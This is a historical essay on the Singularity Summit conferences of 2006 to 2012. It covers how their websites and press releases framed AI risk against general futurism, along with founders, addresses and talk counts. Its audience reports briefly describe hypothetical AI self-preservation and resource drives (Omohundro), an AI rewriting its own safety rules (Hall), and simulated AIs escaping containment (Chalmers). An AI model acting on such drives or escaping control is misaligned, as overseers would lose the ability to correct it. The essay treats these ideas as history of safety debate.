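# The Singularity Summit websites, 2006 to 2012: themes, speakers, sponsors and the place of AI risk

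## The conference, its websites and the surviving copies

The Singularity Summit was a yearly public conference on science, technology and the future. It ran from 2006 to 2012, at first in the San Francisco Bay Area and then alternately in New York and San Francisco. Its speakers included AI researchers, biologists, economists, investors and science-fiction writers. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit, organised it. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to create what they called Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI designed to have good effects for people. In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation co-founded by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, bought the Summit. The institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion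 with the university, and in January 2013 it announced that it would be called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013).

For seven years, a group that existed to make AI safe ran a conference that a visitor could take for a showcase of future technology. It takes some work to establish whether its web pages presented AI safety or future technology in a given year, because the word "Singularity" suited both and the evidence is scattered over mailing lists, blogs and later archives.

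Accounts of who started the Summit differ. MIRI's page *Singularity Summit* credits the institute, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Klein (2008), in *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*, passed on a press release that names Tyler Emerson instead of the institute. Emerson was the institute's executive director at the time, so the difference is minor.

Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program formally hosted the first Summit, with the institute as one of six co-sponsors, according to *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, the announcement that Yudkowsky (2006) sent to a mailing list. When the longevity blog Fight Aging! described the institute as the main force behind the event, in *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, Emerson wrote in to call this "partially accurate" and insist that it was a Stanford event. The institute ran the Summit itself from 2007 on.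 Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, estimated that about 600 people came that year, and MIRI later put the usual audience at over 800.

### One word, three meanings

In a talk at the 2007 Summit, Yudkowsky separated three schools of thought about the Singularity, and he set them out in writing the same month (Yudkowsky, 2007). Each school has a fairly modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

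Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of *accelerating change*. Its core claim is that technological advances help produce further advances, so change speeds up, and people who judge the future by their own lifetimes will expect too little change. The strong claim adds that technological change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

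The *event horizon* idea comes from Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who coined the term "Singularity". Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, making the future different in kind from the past. In the strong version, nobody can predict that future at all, because knowing what a smarter mind would do requires being at least as smart. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves nobody could predict without being able to play at its level. The name refers to the boundary of a black hole, which outside observers cannot see past.

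Yudkowsky's own school, the *intelligence explosion*, goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop in which the improved minds design the next improvement. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average were 0.9, the chain would stop after about ten improvements in total, whereas above one it can keep growing until it reaches a physical limit. Yudkowsky expected such a process to run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons, and to end in minds far more powerful than any human one.

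The three core claims support each other, but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might forecast the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts Vinge, because the forecaster is trying to predict what a superior mind will do, and the intelligence explosion, because progress would no longer keep to its old pace. Yudkowsky complained about people who mashed the three schools into "Singularity paste".

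The Summit's own publicity helped to mix the different schools of thought about the Singularity. The 2006 announcement combines two of them by describing the Singularity as a hypothetical creation of superintelligence "as technology accelerates over the coming decades". An event listing from the same month, *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (michaelroyames, 2006), defines it in the event-horizon sense, as a point past which present models of the future stop giving reliable answers. Laughing Squid (2008) used nearly the same words two years later, which suggests a common source, perhaps the organisers. The 2010 press release, reprinted in *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), relies on Vinge's remark about "closing the loop" between intelligence and technology, which describes the intelligence explosion.

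The word "Singularity" could suit both a technology fair and a warning because it had several meanings. If it means accelerating change, any rapidly advancing technology is on topic, and talks on genomes, robots and longer lives all belong in the programme. If it means an intelligence explosion, most of those subjects matter much less than the question Yudkowsky put to another small conference in 2007: what kind of mind goes through the tipping point first? The possible outcomes in that short talk range from feeding the hungry to instantly wiping out the human species. If it means an event horizon, beyond which nobody can foresee the future, there is reason for both hope and dread.

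The schools correspond only loosely to moods, though. Brain implants are also a route to an intelligence explosion, so a cheerful talk on neuroscience can belong to Yudkowsky's school. The organisers' 2006 question for Kurzweil, the leading accelerationist, included how humans would stay in control. The word "Singularity" on a page therefore doesn't show, by itself, what the page was meant to promote.

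### Two ways to present the same event

The reason a page gives for attending counts as evidence. *AI-risk framing* presents the event as being about the dangers of advanced AI and how to make it safe. An invented example of such site text is "Someone may soon build a machine that outthinks us all, and this weekend is about making sure we survive it." *General futurism* presents the event as a survey of emerging technologies and their promise, with AI as one among several. An invented example is "Come and meet the people behind tomorrow's robots, gene therapies, brain implants and thinking machines."

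Real announcements rarely fit one framing exactly. Emerson (2007) sent out the 2007 announcement, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, with a headline about the "promise and peril of advanced AI". The headline is entirely about AI, and half of it is about danger, so the announcement is closer to the first framing but doesn't fit it exactly.

Most press releases also end with a paragraph about the host, which can be mistaken for a description of the event. In a June 2012 release, which RoboticsTomorrow carried as *Singularity Summit 2012 Registration Now Open* (2012), the organisers described the Summit as an event on "cutting-edge technologies" and listed AI third, after robotics and regenerative medicine. Further down, they described the institute as working on a mathematical theory of safe AI. Only the description of the host is about AI risk, and it would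 have looked much the same under any programme. The description of the event, which is general futurism, is therefore much better evidence of how the organisers presented the Summit.

### Seven editions and their addresses

| Year | Date | City | Venue | Web address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 May | Stanford | Stanford Memorial Auditorium | sss.stanford.edu |
| 2007 | 8–9 September | San Francisco | Palace of Fine Arts | singinst.org/summit2007 |
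| 2008 | 25 October | San Jose | Montgomery Theater | singularitysummit.com |
| 2009 | 3–4 October | New York | Kaufmann Hall, 92nd Street Y | singularitysummit.com |
| 2010 | 14–15 August | San Francisco | Hyatt Regency | singularitysummit.com (inferred) |
| 2011 | 15–16 October | New York | 92nd Street Y | singularitysummit.com (inferred) |
| 2012 | 13–14 October | San Francisco | Nob Hill Masonic Center | singularitysummit.com |

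The Summit's web address changed over the years. The 2006 announcement points to a Stanford site, and the listing by michaelroyames, three days older, gives the same address for the official website. In 2007 the Summit had a page on the institute's site. Among the announcements found, singularitysummit.com first appears in Klein's message of 29 August 2008, though the domain may have existed earlier.

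The site was very probably at singularitysummit.com in 2010 and 2011, since it was there in 2008, 2009 and 2012. The reprint of the 2010 release breaks off where the registration address should be, and The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity Summit 2011* (2011) gives the date and venue but doesn't spell out the address.

The best-preserved copy of the 2007 announcement, in the archive of SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and transhumanism, gives a different address for the Summit's page, intelligence.org/summit2007. Emerson is very unlikely to have typed that address. According to the chronology in Timelines, the institute used singinst.org from 2000, moved to singularity.org in June 2012, and opened intelligence.org in February 2013. MIRI described intelligence.org as a new domain in January 2013.

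Somebody probably replaced the old domain with the new one throughout the archive. A line at the foot of each archived message dates the present version of the pages to 17 July 2013, a few months after the move. In the 2006 message, the institute's web address is intelligence.org, but Emerson's email address, spelled out as "emerson at singinst dot org" to foil spammers, still has the old domain. In the 2007 message, "singinst.org" survives in one link and in the signature. Mediamatic's *The Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), an events listing outside the archive, also has the old domain in the address www.singinst.org/summit2007/.

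Nothing suggests that anyone altered the wording of the messages, so they remain good evidence for everything except the institute's addresses. The 2008 address is also reliable, because the blog post *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) reprints that year's release independently of SL4, with the same link to singularitysummit.com. Anyone looking for old copies of the Summit's pages needs the right address for each year, since a search only under singularitysummit.com will miss the first two editions, and the SL4 archive gives the wrong address for the second.

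### What each kind of copy can show

A snapshot is a dated copy of a web page kept by an archive such as the Wayback Machine. It is the best evidence of what a visitor saw on a given day, including the menu and the order of things on the page. If a page differs between two snapshots, the change happened at an unknown point between them, so Timelines can place the start of intelligence.org only between 11 and 28 February 2013.

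Dated press releases survive for most years and preserve the organisers' complete wording. The organisers wrote them for journalists, so the pitch in them may differ from the one on the site's front page.

Blog reprints come closer to the site but include only what the blogger chose to copy. *Singularity Summit in San Francisco 8,9 September 2007* (2007) quotes a passage of Kurzweil's from the site's overview page about how the coming epoch will change everything that gives life meaning, "including death itself", and remarks that it sounds like a religious conversion. Long Now's *Singularity Summit* (2007) quotes a sentence from the same website about "a window of opportunity to shape how we develop advanced artificial intelligence". The two excerpts give different impressions of the 2007 site, the first of Kurzweil's futurism and the second of a call to guide the development of AI. The wording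 of the second excerpt also varies between copies. Long Now has "outstanding" thinkers who will "examine" the moment, while Modha (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, has "leading" thinkers who will "address and debate" it. The organisers may have revised the text over the summer, or used two versions at once.

One page of the site survives as a printout, Singularity Institute (2009). It is the media page of singularitysummit.com, printed on 19 July 2009, and it preserves the menu, the footer and the full text of a news release from three days before. The organisers published the same text of that release on the site as they sent to the press. The images are missing (the heading "Lead Partner" has nothing under it), and one page from July can't show what the whole site contained in October.

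MIRI compiled its list of talks for its own archive, not to attract an audience. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) mentions the archive of talks from all seven years, so it existed by 28 February 2013. The list is the best single guide to what speakers talked about, and it links to many recordings and transcripts. It has gaps, though, and may omit talks that nobody recorded, so a missing entry does not prove that a talk was not given. The entries for 2008 to 2011 are almost entirely in alphabetical order by title, so they do not show the order in which the talks were given.

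Talk titles can also be misleading. In 2007 the sociologist James Hughes gave a talk called "Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?". A count of titles containing "risk" or "friendly" would miss this talk, but its transcript (Hughes, 2007) is largely about danger. Hughes told the audience that human-level AI was "probably very dangerous" and wanted governments and security firms to build detectors and countermeasures against self-willed machine intelligence.

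A speaker page from June can differ from the October programme, even on the same site, because organisers post names as people accept, partly to sell tickets, and keep inviting others while some of the first drop out. In July, Wood's *Towards a mind-stretching weekend in New York* (2011) linked to the "confirmed speakers so far" for an event in October. The June 2012 release listed the economist Tyler Cowen and the roboticist Sebastian Thrun as confirmed speakers, but neither has a talk in MIRI's list for that year. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was not yet in the release, but he appears in MIRI's list and in the final line-up reported in io9's *Vernor Vinge and Temple Grandin to speak at Singularity Summit 2012* (2012). The June page is still the better evidence of how the organisers wanted the event to look while they were selling it, but the later records are needed to establish what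 the audience heard.

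## Themes and stated purpose, year by year

In some years, the case for the Summit on the website was quite different from the one in the press releases, so it matters where a phrase appeared.

### 2006 and 2007: advanced AI and its outcome

The headline of the first press release, dated 13 April 2006, announced an exploration of the future of "superintelligence". The summit's printed programme, whose introduction appears in Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* (2006), defined the word as any future intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, and gave AI only as a possible example.

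The release that Yudkowsky forwarded lists one question for each of nine speakers, and most of the questions concern danger or control. Yudkowsky's was how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit. Kurzweil's was whether the Singularity would arrive gradually or rapidly, and how humans would stay in control. Christine Peterson, who worked on nanotechnology policy, was to address how to bring humanity and the biosphere safely through it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was to consider how likely a network of "superminds" was to eclipse or absorb people within a few decades. The novelist Cory Doctorow's question was "Will our technology serve us, or control us?", and the futurist Max More's was whether people's emotional and ethical intelligence would keep up with their growing cognitive abilities. Only two questions were purely technical. The nanotechnology pioneer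 Eric Drexler's was about a feedback loop in manufacturing, and Thrun's was how AI compared with human skill after a recent race of driverless cars.

The question for the philosopher Nick Bostrom is whether superintelligence could help to reduce existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The example given is people using advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism, so AI appears here as a possible remedy rather than the source of the danger.

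The website's introduction, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Singularity Summit at Stanford this Saturday* (2006), was milder. In general terms, it invited people to explore "the rising impact of science and technology on society" and to learn about a "controversial idea". In *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, a message sent three days before the event, Hibbard (2006) complained that none of the speakers' statements on the site suggested that anyone would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. Hibbard didn't think the speakers overlooked danger, and described Yudkowsky as very clear about it, but saw no one proposing a political response short of the total ban on radical technologies that the writer Bill McKibben wanted.

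The 2006 press release was mainly about AI, including whether it might be dangerous. In it, Todd Davies of Stanford said that some people were working to hasten the Singularity while others thought it unlikely, or "even dangerous and undesirable". The release is fairly close to AI-risk framing, while the site's introduction is closer to general futurism.

The 2007 publicity was much more direct. Emerson gave the theme as "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity" in the invitation, and asked in the press release what the benefits and dangers of advanced AI were, how far off self-improving AI was, and how to prepare for it. Emerson argued that people had "temporary but powerful leverage to influence the outcome", that only a small group of scientists knew the central issues, and that the Summit was meant to widen the discussion.

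The phrase "promise and peril" comes from the headline of the press release, but the idea of a "window of opportunity" was also on the website. Luttrell (2007), in *Singularity Summit 2007*, copied the site's introduction on 5 September, three days before the event. It continues with the claim that science may take humanity beyond its "boundary of intelligence" within this century, and that this possibility "deserves thoughtful consideration". The number of thinkers is 18 in Luttrell's copy, but 17 in the version quoted by Long Now (2007) and in the press release of 13 August. The organisers probably revised the page in the last few weeks before the event, when they added a speaker.

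AI risk was more clearly the leading theme in 2007 than in any other year. The main reason given for attending was that advanced AI might go well or badly and that people could still affect which. The tone varied between speakers, and even within a single interview. *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence* (Abate, 2007) quoted Thiel, the event's main backer, as saying that "There is still time to affect this". In the same interview he described the Summit's purpose in a far more relaxed way, saying it was good for humans to think about the future "every once in a while".

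### 2008 and 2009: a visionary community

The full title in the 2008 press release was "Singularity Summit 2008: Opportunity, Risk, Leadership". Long Now's *Singularity Summit 02008* (2008) lists the same three words as the event's focus, though Long Now may have copied them from the press release.

The release, as reprinted in *Singularity Summit 2008*, hardly mentions risk after the title. It says participants will see where humanity is heading, get to know the people setting that direction, and "leave inspired to create a better world". The stated purpose is to build "a visionary community" for dialogue and action on complex, long-term issues that may transform the world. That sentence doesn't mention AI, but AI is prominent elsewhere in the release, which includes the view of Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, that the gap between humans and machines would close by 2050.

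The site used much of the same language as the release. In the release, the Summit explores "the biggest idea of our time: the Singularity", but in the site text excerpted by Foresight Institute (2008), it explores "the biggest ideas of our time", which could cover almost any topic. The site also offered "a unique networking opportunity" and a directory of fellow participants, which could appeal even to someone with no interest in AI. General futurism was the main theme in 2008, although the Summit's title seems to give risk a third of the programme.

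The evidence of what the site looked like is firmer for 2009. A July printout of the Singularity Institute's page has "Thinking About Thinking" at the top. It is the only slogan from the seven years that appears as a tagline on a dated copy of the site. The slogan suits a conference about minds of every sort, including human brains, uploaded minds and machines, and it implies neither hope nor fear.

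The press release on the same page describes a conference on "increasing intelligence and accelerating change" and advertises experts on forecasting, venture capital, emerging technologies, consciousness and life extension. This is general futurism, with the mind as its unifying subject. The words "artificial intelligence" occur only once, in the name of the Swiss institute where one speaker worked. The statement of purpose is almost the same as in 2008, except that the issues which "may transform the world" now "are transforming" it.

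The introduction from the 2006 Stanford summit was also still in use. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) repeats the 2006 phrase "a rare gathering of thinkers" but names the Singularity Institute as host instead of Stanford.

### 2010 to 2012: emerging technologies

In 2010 the organisers announced a change of subject. Their press release, dated 2 June and reproduced in Miah's *The Singularity Summit* (2010), has a headline about "intelligence augmentation", meaning the improvement of existing minds, for example with drugs or brain implants. Michael Vassar, by then the institute's president, explained that the conference was shifting towards neuroscience, bioscience and cognitive enhancement, and called this "the other route to the Singularity", the first being AI.

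The release doesn't mention the dangers of an intelligence explosion reached by that route. The most explicit ethical question in the copy titled *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* is Irene Pepperberg's. She studied parrot intelligence and was to discuss the creation of intelligent life "less powerful than ourselves". The institute existed to address nearly the opposite worry, that AI would become more powerful than humans.

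The choice of audience doesn't explain the omission. *Singularity Summit 2010 in San Francisco to Explore Intelligence Augmentation* (McCabe, 2010) advertised the event on the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with existential risks. Its readers probably needed little persuading that new technology might be dangerous, but McCabe still offered them research on intelligence enhancement and regenerative medicine, and the company of some of "the smartest and most ambitious people you'll ever meet".

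Other notices from that summer describe the event even more broadly. Beale (2010), in *The Singularity Summit 2010*, gives the summit's goal as better thinking about the future and more public awareness of "radical technologies under development today". The user michaelanissimov (2010), in *Singularity Summit 2010 Emerging Technologies Conference*, uses the 2008 slogan about the biggest ideas of our time and calls the summit the West Coast's "premier event for emerging technologies". The notice then lists ten topics, with AI second, between computational neuroscience and brain-computer interfaces.

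The website itself seems to have changed less than the press releases. Xconomy's *The Singularity Summit* (2010) quotes the "rare gathering of thinkers" text from "the event website", now with an invitation to "everyone interested in the future of the human species". So the site used the same introduction in 2006 and 2010, though the press releases from those years were very different. Its description of the event was quite general from the beginning, which readers who compare only the press releases may miss.

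AI returned to the headline in 2011 with IBM's Watson computer, which had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February. The press release copied by Wood advertised a "TED-style conference" on Watson and "other exciting developments in emerging technologies". TED is a conference series known for short, polished talks to a general audience. The comparison to TED was evidently part of the standard pitch, since The Kurzweil Library used it in June and it was still in the event description that Arrison (2011) passed on in October in *Singularity Summit in NYC Next Week*.

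The release discusses one harm from AI, unemployment. Ken Jennings, one of the beaten champions, compares his defeat to factory workers losing their jobs to robots and wonders who will be next. The release mentions machines taking over the world only in Jennings's joke about welcoming "our new computer overlords". Kurzweil predicts that Watson's successors will be far superior to humans, but the release presents this as good news about technology and then turns to economics and innovation. AI gets more space than in 2009 or 2010, but the framing is still general futurism.

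The 2012 description is the broadest. The June press release called the Summit the "premier event on cutting-edge technologies", close to the phrase from the 2010 listing, and Kurzweil Library's *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012) repeated it in July. In August, 33rd Square's *Excitement Building For The 2012 Singularity Summit* (2012) added a second description, an "annual conference on science, technology, and the future", which MIRI later used on its own page about the Summit. The accompanying list of topics ends with "big picture issues on the trajectory of human civilization", about the closest it comes to mentioning catastrophe. A September notice, Boing Boing's *Singularity Summit San Francisco, Oct 13/14* (2012), names two themes, "Minds and Machines" and "Emerging Technologies and Science".

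In December, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit, which it called one of the premier annual conferences "focused on Artificial Intelligence". This description gave AI a more central place than the organisers' own advertising had six months earlier.

### How the host described itself

The press releases' separate descriptions of the host changed too, though not always in step with their descriptions of the event.

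| Year | The institute's description of itself in Summit press releases |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Advances "beneficial artificial intelligence, the singularity, and global catastrophic risks" as research fields |
| 2007 | Exists for "the study of safe advanced AI" |
| 2008 | Studies "the benefits and risks of advanced artificial intelligence systems" |
| 2009 | Studies "the benefits and risks of advanced technologies" |
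| 2010 | Named as host, with no description |
| 2011 | Named as Yudkowsky's employer, with no description |
| 2012 | Raises awareness of the "promise and peril" of advanced AI and develops a mathematical theory of safe AI |

In the 2006 entry, the institute meant advancing the study of catastrophic risks, although the wording literally refers to advancing the risks themselves. The same paragraph gives the institute's main goal as ensuring the creation of beneficial AI.

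From 2007 to 2009, the event's description and the host's description of itself both became steadily vaguer. "Safe" was replaced by "benefits and risks", and then AI by technology in general. The 2009 release also left "for Artificial Intelligence" out of the institute's name, so someone who read only that release would not have learned that the host worked on AI.

The organisers evidently remained interested in AI risk in the later years but stopped presenting it as the main reason to attend. In a document from around 2011, Singularity Institute staff wrote that the institute existed to ensure that the effects of advanced machine intelligence "are beneficial for society". The 2012 press release carried by RoboticsTomorrow is more specific about safe AI than any since 2007.

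### Who gets the credit for founding it

The list of founders also changed. In the 2007 press release, Emerson claimed sole credit ("I have created the summit"). A year later, the organisers named Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders. By July 2009, Vassar was the press contact, and Emerson's name no longer appeared in the publicity.

Xconomy wrote in 2010 that Kurzweil and Thiel founded the institute in 2006, but it began six years earlier. The writer probably garbled a sentence about the founding of the Summit, in which case the official version no longer mentioned Emerson by then. In July 2012 Kurzweil Library credited Kurzweil, Thiel and the institute with founding the Summit, which it called the "first academic symposium" on the technological Singularity. That December, Singularity University credited the institute alone. A version that circulated later credits Yudkowsky, Kurzweil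 and Thiel.

The 2006 documents best support crediting Emerson with founding the Summit. He was a press contact for the first one and moderated it with Thiel. The documents list Kurzweil as keynote speaker and Yudkowsky as one of the other speakers, though either may also have helped plan it, and Stanford's role complicates any claim to sole credit. But the person who had argued most explicitly that the Summit was about influencing the outcome of advanced AI disappeared from the story of its founding, while Kurzweil and Thiel, whose famous names were much more useful for selling tickets, stayed in it.

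### What publicity leaves out

Organisers write publicity to attract an audience, so it is poor evidence of their private beliefs. The 2010 press release was mild and quoted Vassar on bioscience and cognitive enhancement. But the same year, Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* quoted him as saying that you and everyone you love will either "be killed by robots" or live forever.

Web text can also be out of date. In April 2006 a reader of Fight Aging! accused the institute of being eager to bring about the Singularity, and quoted a page of its website on accelerating the Singularity "in order to hasten its human benefits". Another commenter protested that everyone involved was "horribly afraid" of a disaster. Emerson replied that they were not confident of a good outcome, and admitted that some of the site was four or five years old. The reader had understood the page correctly, but it no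 longer reflected the institute's views.

Advertising a broad range of topics may have helped the Singularity Institute pursue its narrower mission. In the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the executive director counted the Summit as "movement-building" that had gathered supporters for the mission and a pool of potential researchers. On that account, it made sense to advertise robots and regenerative medicine to people who had never heard of Friendly AI, then introduce them to it at the event. The 2009 press release doesn't mention any danger from AI, but MIRI lists talks from that year on "giant risks" and on shaping the intelligence explosion.

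## The speaker lists and what listeners reported

After 2007 the Summit's publicity dealt less and less with AI risk. The programme may not have changed in the same way, since speakers choose their own words and the institute could always give its own staff a slot. MIRI's list of talks allows a rough check.

### Counting the titles

The count below covers 126 talks from the list's 148 entries. It excludes welcomes, introductions, panels, debates, interviews, question sessions, Kurzweil's "Follow up" from 2006, and a 2012 slot that several young speakers shared.

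Under the strict rule, a talk counts if its title mentions AI and either danger from it or making it safe, friendly or beneficial. Under the loose rule, a talk also counts if its title names the Singularity, an intelligence explosion, superintelligence or self-improving AI, and concerns how it would unfold or what it would mean for people.

| Year | Talks | Strict rule | Added by the loose rule | Loose total |
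|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 11 | 1: Bostrom, "Artificial Intelligence and existential risks" | 4: Kurzweil, "The Singularity: a hard or soft takeoff?"; More, "Will Superintelligence come with Superwisdom?"; Peterson, "Bringing Humanity and the Biosphere through the Singularity"; Yudkowsky, "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion" | 5 |
| 2007 | 19 | 1: Yudkowsky, "The Challenge of Friendly AI" | 4: Brooks, "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event"; Goertzel, "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity"; Harper, "Superintelligence, the 'Dilemma of Power'"; Omohundro, "The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence" | 5 |
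| 2008 | 13 | 0 | 1: Miller, "Societal reactions to the Singularity" | 1 |
| 2009 | 26 | 1: Goertzel, "Pathways to beneficial artificial general intelligence" | 1: Salamon, "Shaping the intelligence explosion" | 2 |
| 2010 | 20 | 1: David Hanson, "Why Characters Are Key to Friendly A.I." | 0 | 1 |
| 2011 | 23 | 1: Yudkowsky, "Open problems in friendly artificial intelligence" | 0 | 1 |
| 2012 | 14 | 0 | 1: Muehlhauser, "The Singularity, Promise and Peril" | 1 |

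The strict count never rises above one, even in 2007, when the publicity was most explicit about danger. The loose count falls from 10 of 30 talks in the first two years to 6 of 96 in the other five. This count involves some judgement, but adding Doctorow's "Singularity or Dark Age?" and Hofstadter's musings on "the Singularity scenario", both from 2006, would make the fall steeper.

The talk by Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, is a borderline case. Its title fails the strict rule because it doesn't mention AI, and "Singularity" can mean several things. But according to Mic's *Human Immortality*, he conceded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, was unlikely to suit humanity's goals. He called new mathematics for friendly AI the key to saving the world. Counting by content instead of title gives one strict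 talk in 2012.

By contrast, Goertzel's 2009 talk passes the strict rule in MIRI's version, but the programme Andy Ross reproduced in *Singularity Summit 2009* includes the subtitle "Virtual pets, robot children, artificial bioscientists, and beyond", so the talk was probably more about building AGI than about keeping it safe. David Hanson's talk is also doubtful, since he builds robots with lifelike faces and may have meant "friendly" in the everyday sense.

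An earlier index, *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, covers 2006 to 2011 and was online by December 2011. It includes every talk counted above for those years but differs slightly from MIRI's list. For example, it leaves out Yudkowsky's 2010 talk and credits Sam Adams's talk on superstition and forgetfulness to Wendell Wallach, although Bailey, who was there, heard Adams give it.

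The zero for 2008 is less certain. The press release in *Singularity Summit 2008* names 21 speakers, but only 17 of them appear in MIRI's list. The other four are Thiel, Yudkowsky, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the roboticist Ruzena Bajcsy. They may still have spoken, because the list has gaps. Yudkowsky matters most to the count because he gave the strict talk in two other years. The 2009 records also disagree. Ross's programme includes a talk on DNA by the chemist Ned Seeman, which is missing from MIRI's list.

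### What the audience heard

The 2007 audience heard more about danger than the talk titles suggest. Bailey's report describes at least five speakers who discussed it, and both rules miss two of them, J. Storrs Hall and James Hughes.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would behave like the perfectly rational agent of economic theory and would have four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. It would protect its utility function, the measure of what it is trying to achieve, by building in redundancy and entering alliances for mutual defence. Its drive to acquire resources could make it a dangerous competitor to humans. His remedy was to teach AIs the highest human values, such as love and compassion.

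Hall and Yudkowsky both explained why that is harder than it sounds. Hall's title, "Asimov's laws of robotics — revised", refers to the novelist Isaac Asimov's rules for keeping robots harmless, which Asimov's own stories show to be inadequate. Fixed rules become outdated, Hall said, and an AI that can read its own source code could change them anyway. Hall wanted AIs to have something like a conscience, which can extend a rule to a new situation. Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine ancient Greeks building an AI with their values, which would have vetoed a civilisation that outlaws slavery and gives women rights.

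Hall also wanted the source code to be open. He borrowed an argument from the economist Robin Hanson that people already live with "superhuman psychopaths", namely corporations, and that outside audits help restrain them. Hughes suggested treating AI like nuclear weapons, which only governments may own. Bailey objected that governments can be psychopaths too, and that nobody could permanently stop others from building AI in secret. Charles Harper of the Templeton Foundation complained more generally that science creates new powers faster than cultures learn to handle them.

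Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, was not worried. He asked the audience to imagine AIs working on ageing around the clock, doing the work of 100,000 scientists. He expected AI to arrive in under ten years, and quite likely in under five.

The 2008 Summit was much more cheerful. Wood (2008), in *The Singularity will go mainstream*, described the highlights talk by talk and mentioned no speaker who warned about AI escaping human control. The closest was Marshall Brain, the founder of HowStuffWorks, who spoke about robots replacing shop assistants, drivers and teachers. The audience applauded during Cynthia Breazeal's talk when a video showed the robot Leonardo acting on what it had worked out about people's beliefs, including false ones. Dharmendra Modha of IBM described simulating a rat's brain at a tenth of its real speed and expected a full-speed simulation of a human brain by 2018.

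Even the one 2008 talk that meets the loose rule had little to do with how an intelligence explosion might go. In it, the economist James Miller discussed how people would behave once they believed that something like paradise was 20 or 30 years away. They would avoid danger and long-term investments, and sign up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. They might also stop learning foreign languages if they expected technology to make the effort pointless.

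Speakers returned to the danger of AI in 2009. In Ross's running order, Anna Salamon of the institute spoke first after the introduction, on shaping the intelligence explosion, and the program ended with Yudkowsky on "giant risks" and a second talk by Salamon. In the *Popular Science* report that Ross excerpts, Salamon calls smarter-than-human AI inevitable and dangerous, because an AI with different goals might compete with people for resources. She wanted work to begin at once on building helpful aims into its basic architecture. The New Atlantis (2009), a journal of technology and society that blogged from the hall, called her first talk "a fairly standard 'promise and peril' opening speech".

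Two other talks from that year were about AI risk but fail both rules. The title of Yudkowsky's talk doesn't mention AI, but according to the Singularity Hub report in Ross's collection, it concerned the unacceptable consequences of mishandling the Singularity and AGI. In "Simulation and the singularity", the philosopher David Chalmers proposed evolving AI inside a simulated world and selecting the smartest programs. The world would have to be "leak-proof", so that its inhabitants couldn't learn about their makers too early and escape. Once they were as intelligent as humans, they might build something smarter and start an intelligence explosion inside the simulation. People would then have to merge with the result, live beside it as a lower form of life, or switch it off. Chalmers favoured merging, by replacing neurons one at a time with digital equivalents while the person stayed awake.

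Thiel, the event's main backer, asked the same audience to vote on which of seven scenarios worried them most. The first was robots killing everyone after the Singularity, the danger that the institute existed to prevent. The others were engineered plagues, runaway nanotechnology, nuclear war, a world dictatorship, global warming, and the Singularity taking too long to happen. According to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, Thiel himself chose the last, because he thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline.

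The crowd's favourites had little to do with either fear. In *Machine Intelligence*, a report for *Forbes*, Myers (2009) picked out Brad Templeton's videos of self-driving cars, with the promise that "Robots won't drink and drive". Myers also quoted Vassar's prediction that humans after the Singularity would be as powerless as jellyfish are today.

A 2012 transcript shows how much a title can hide. The novelist Vinge (2012), in *Who’s Afraid of First Movers?*, described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

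- ordinary AI research
- intelligence amplification, in which computers extend a human mind
- "digital gaia", a world full of networked microprocessors
- the internet combined with hundreds of millions of people

Vinge pointed out that in biology, first movers have sometimes "done terrible things to their potential competitors". He was still hopeful, because he thought people working together over the internet had a good chance of coming first and could then guide the other developments safely. Digital gaia frightened him most. He said that if the objects around us ran on software, physical reality might become as unstable as the financial markets.

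A listener asked how the crowd would reduce the other risks in practice. Vinge admitted he was tempted not to answer, then said that a group mind could examine more things that might go wrong and more ways to prevent them. He had no idea how to deal with digital gaia. The talk was about AI risk, although it counts under neither rule. The title of Stuart Armstrong's talk that year, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong 2012), was also neutral, but the moderator introduced him as a researcher on "the risks and possibilities of artificial intelligence".

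Reports from the stage therefore support part of what the count suggests. AI risk was a common subject in 2007 and apparently almost absent in 2008. In 2009 and 2012 it was more prominent than the titles imply, but still a minority interest. Mic described "an aura of exuberance" in 2012 and attendees who were certain the future would be better.

### From AI researchers to psychologists

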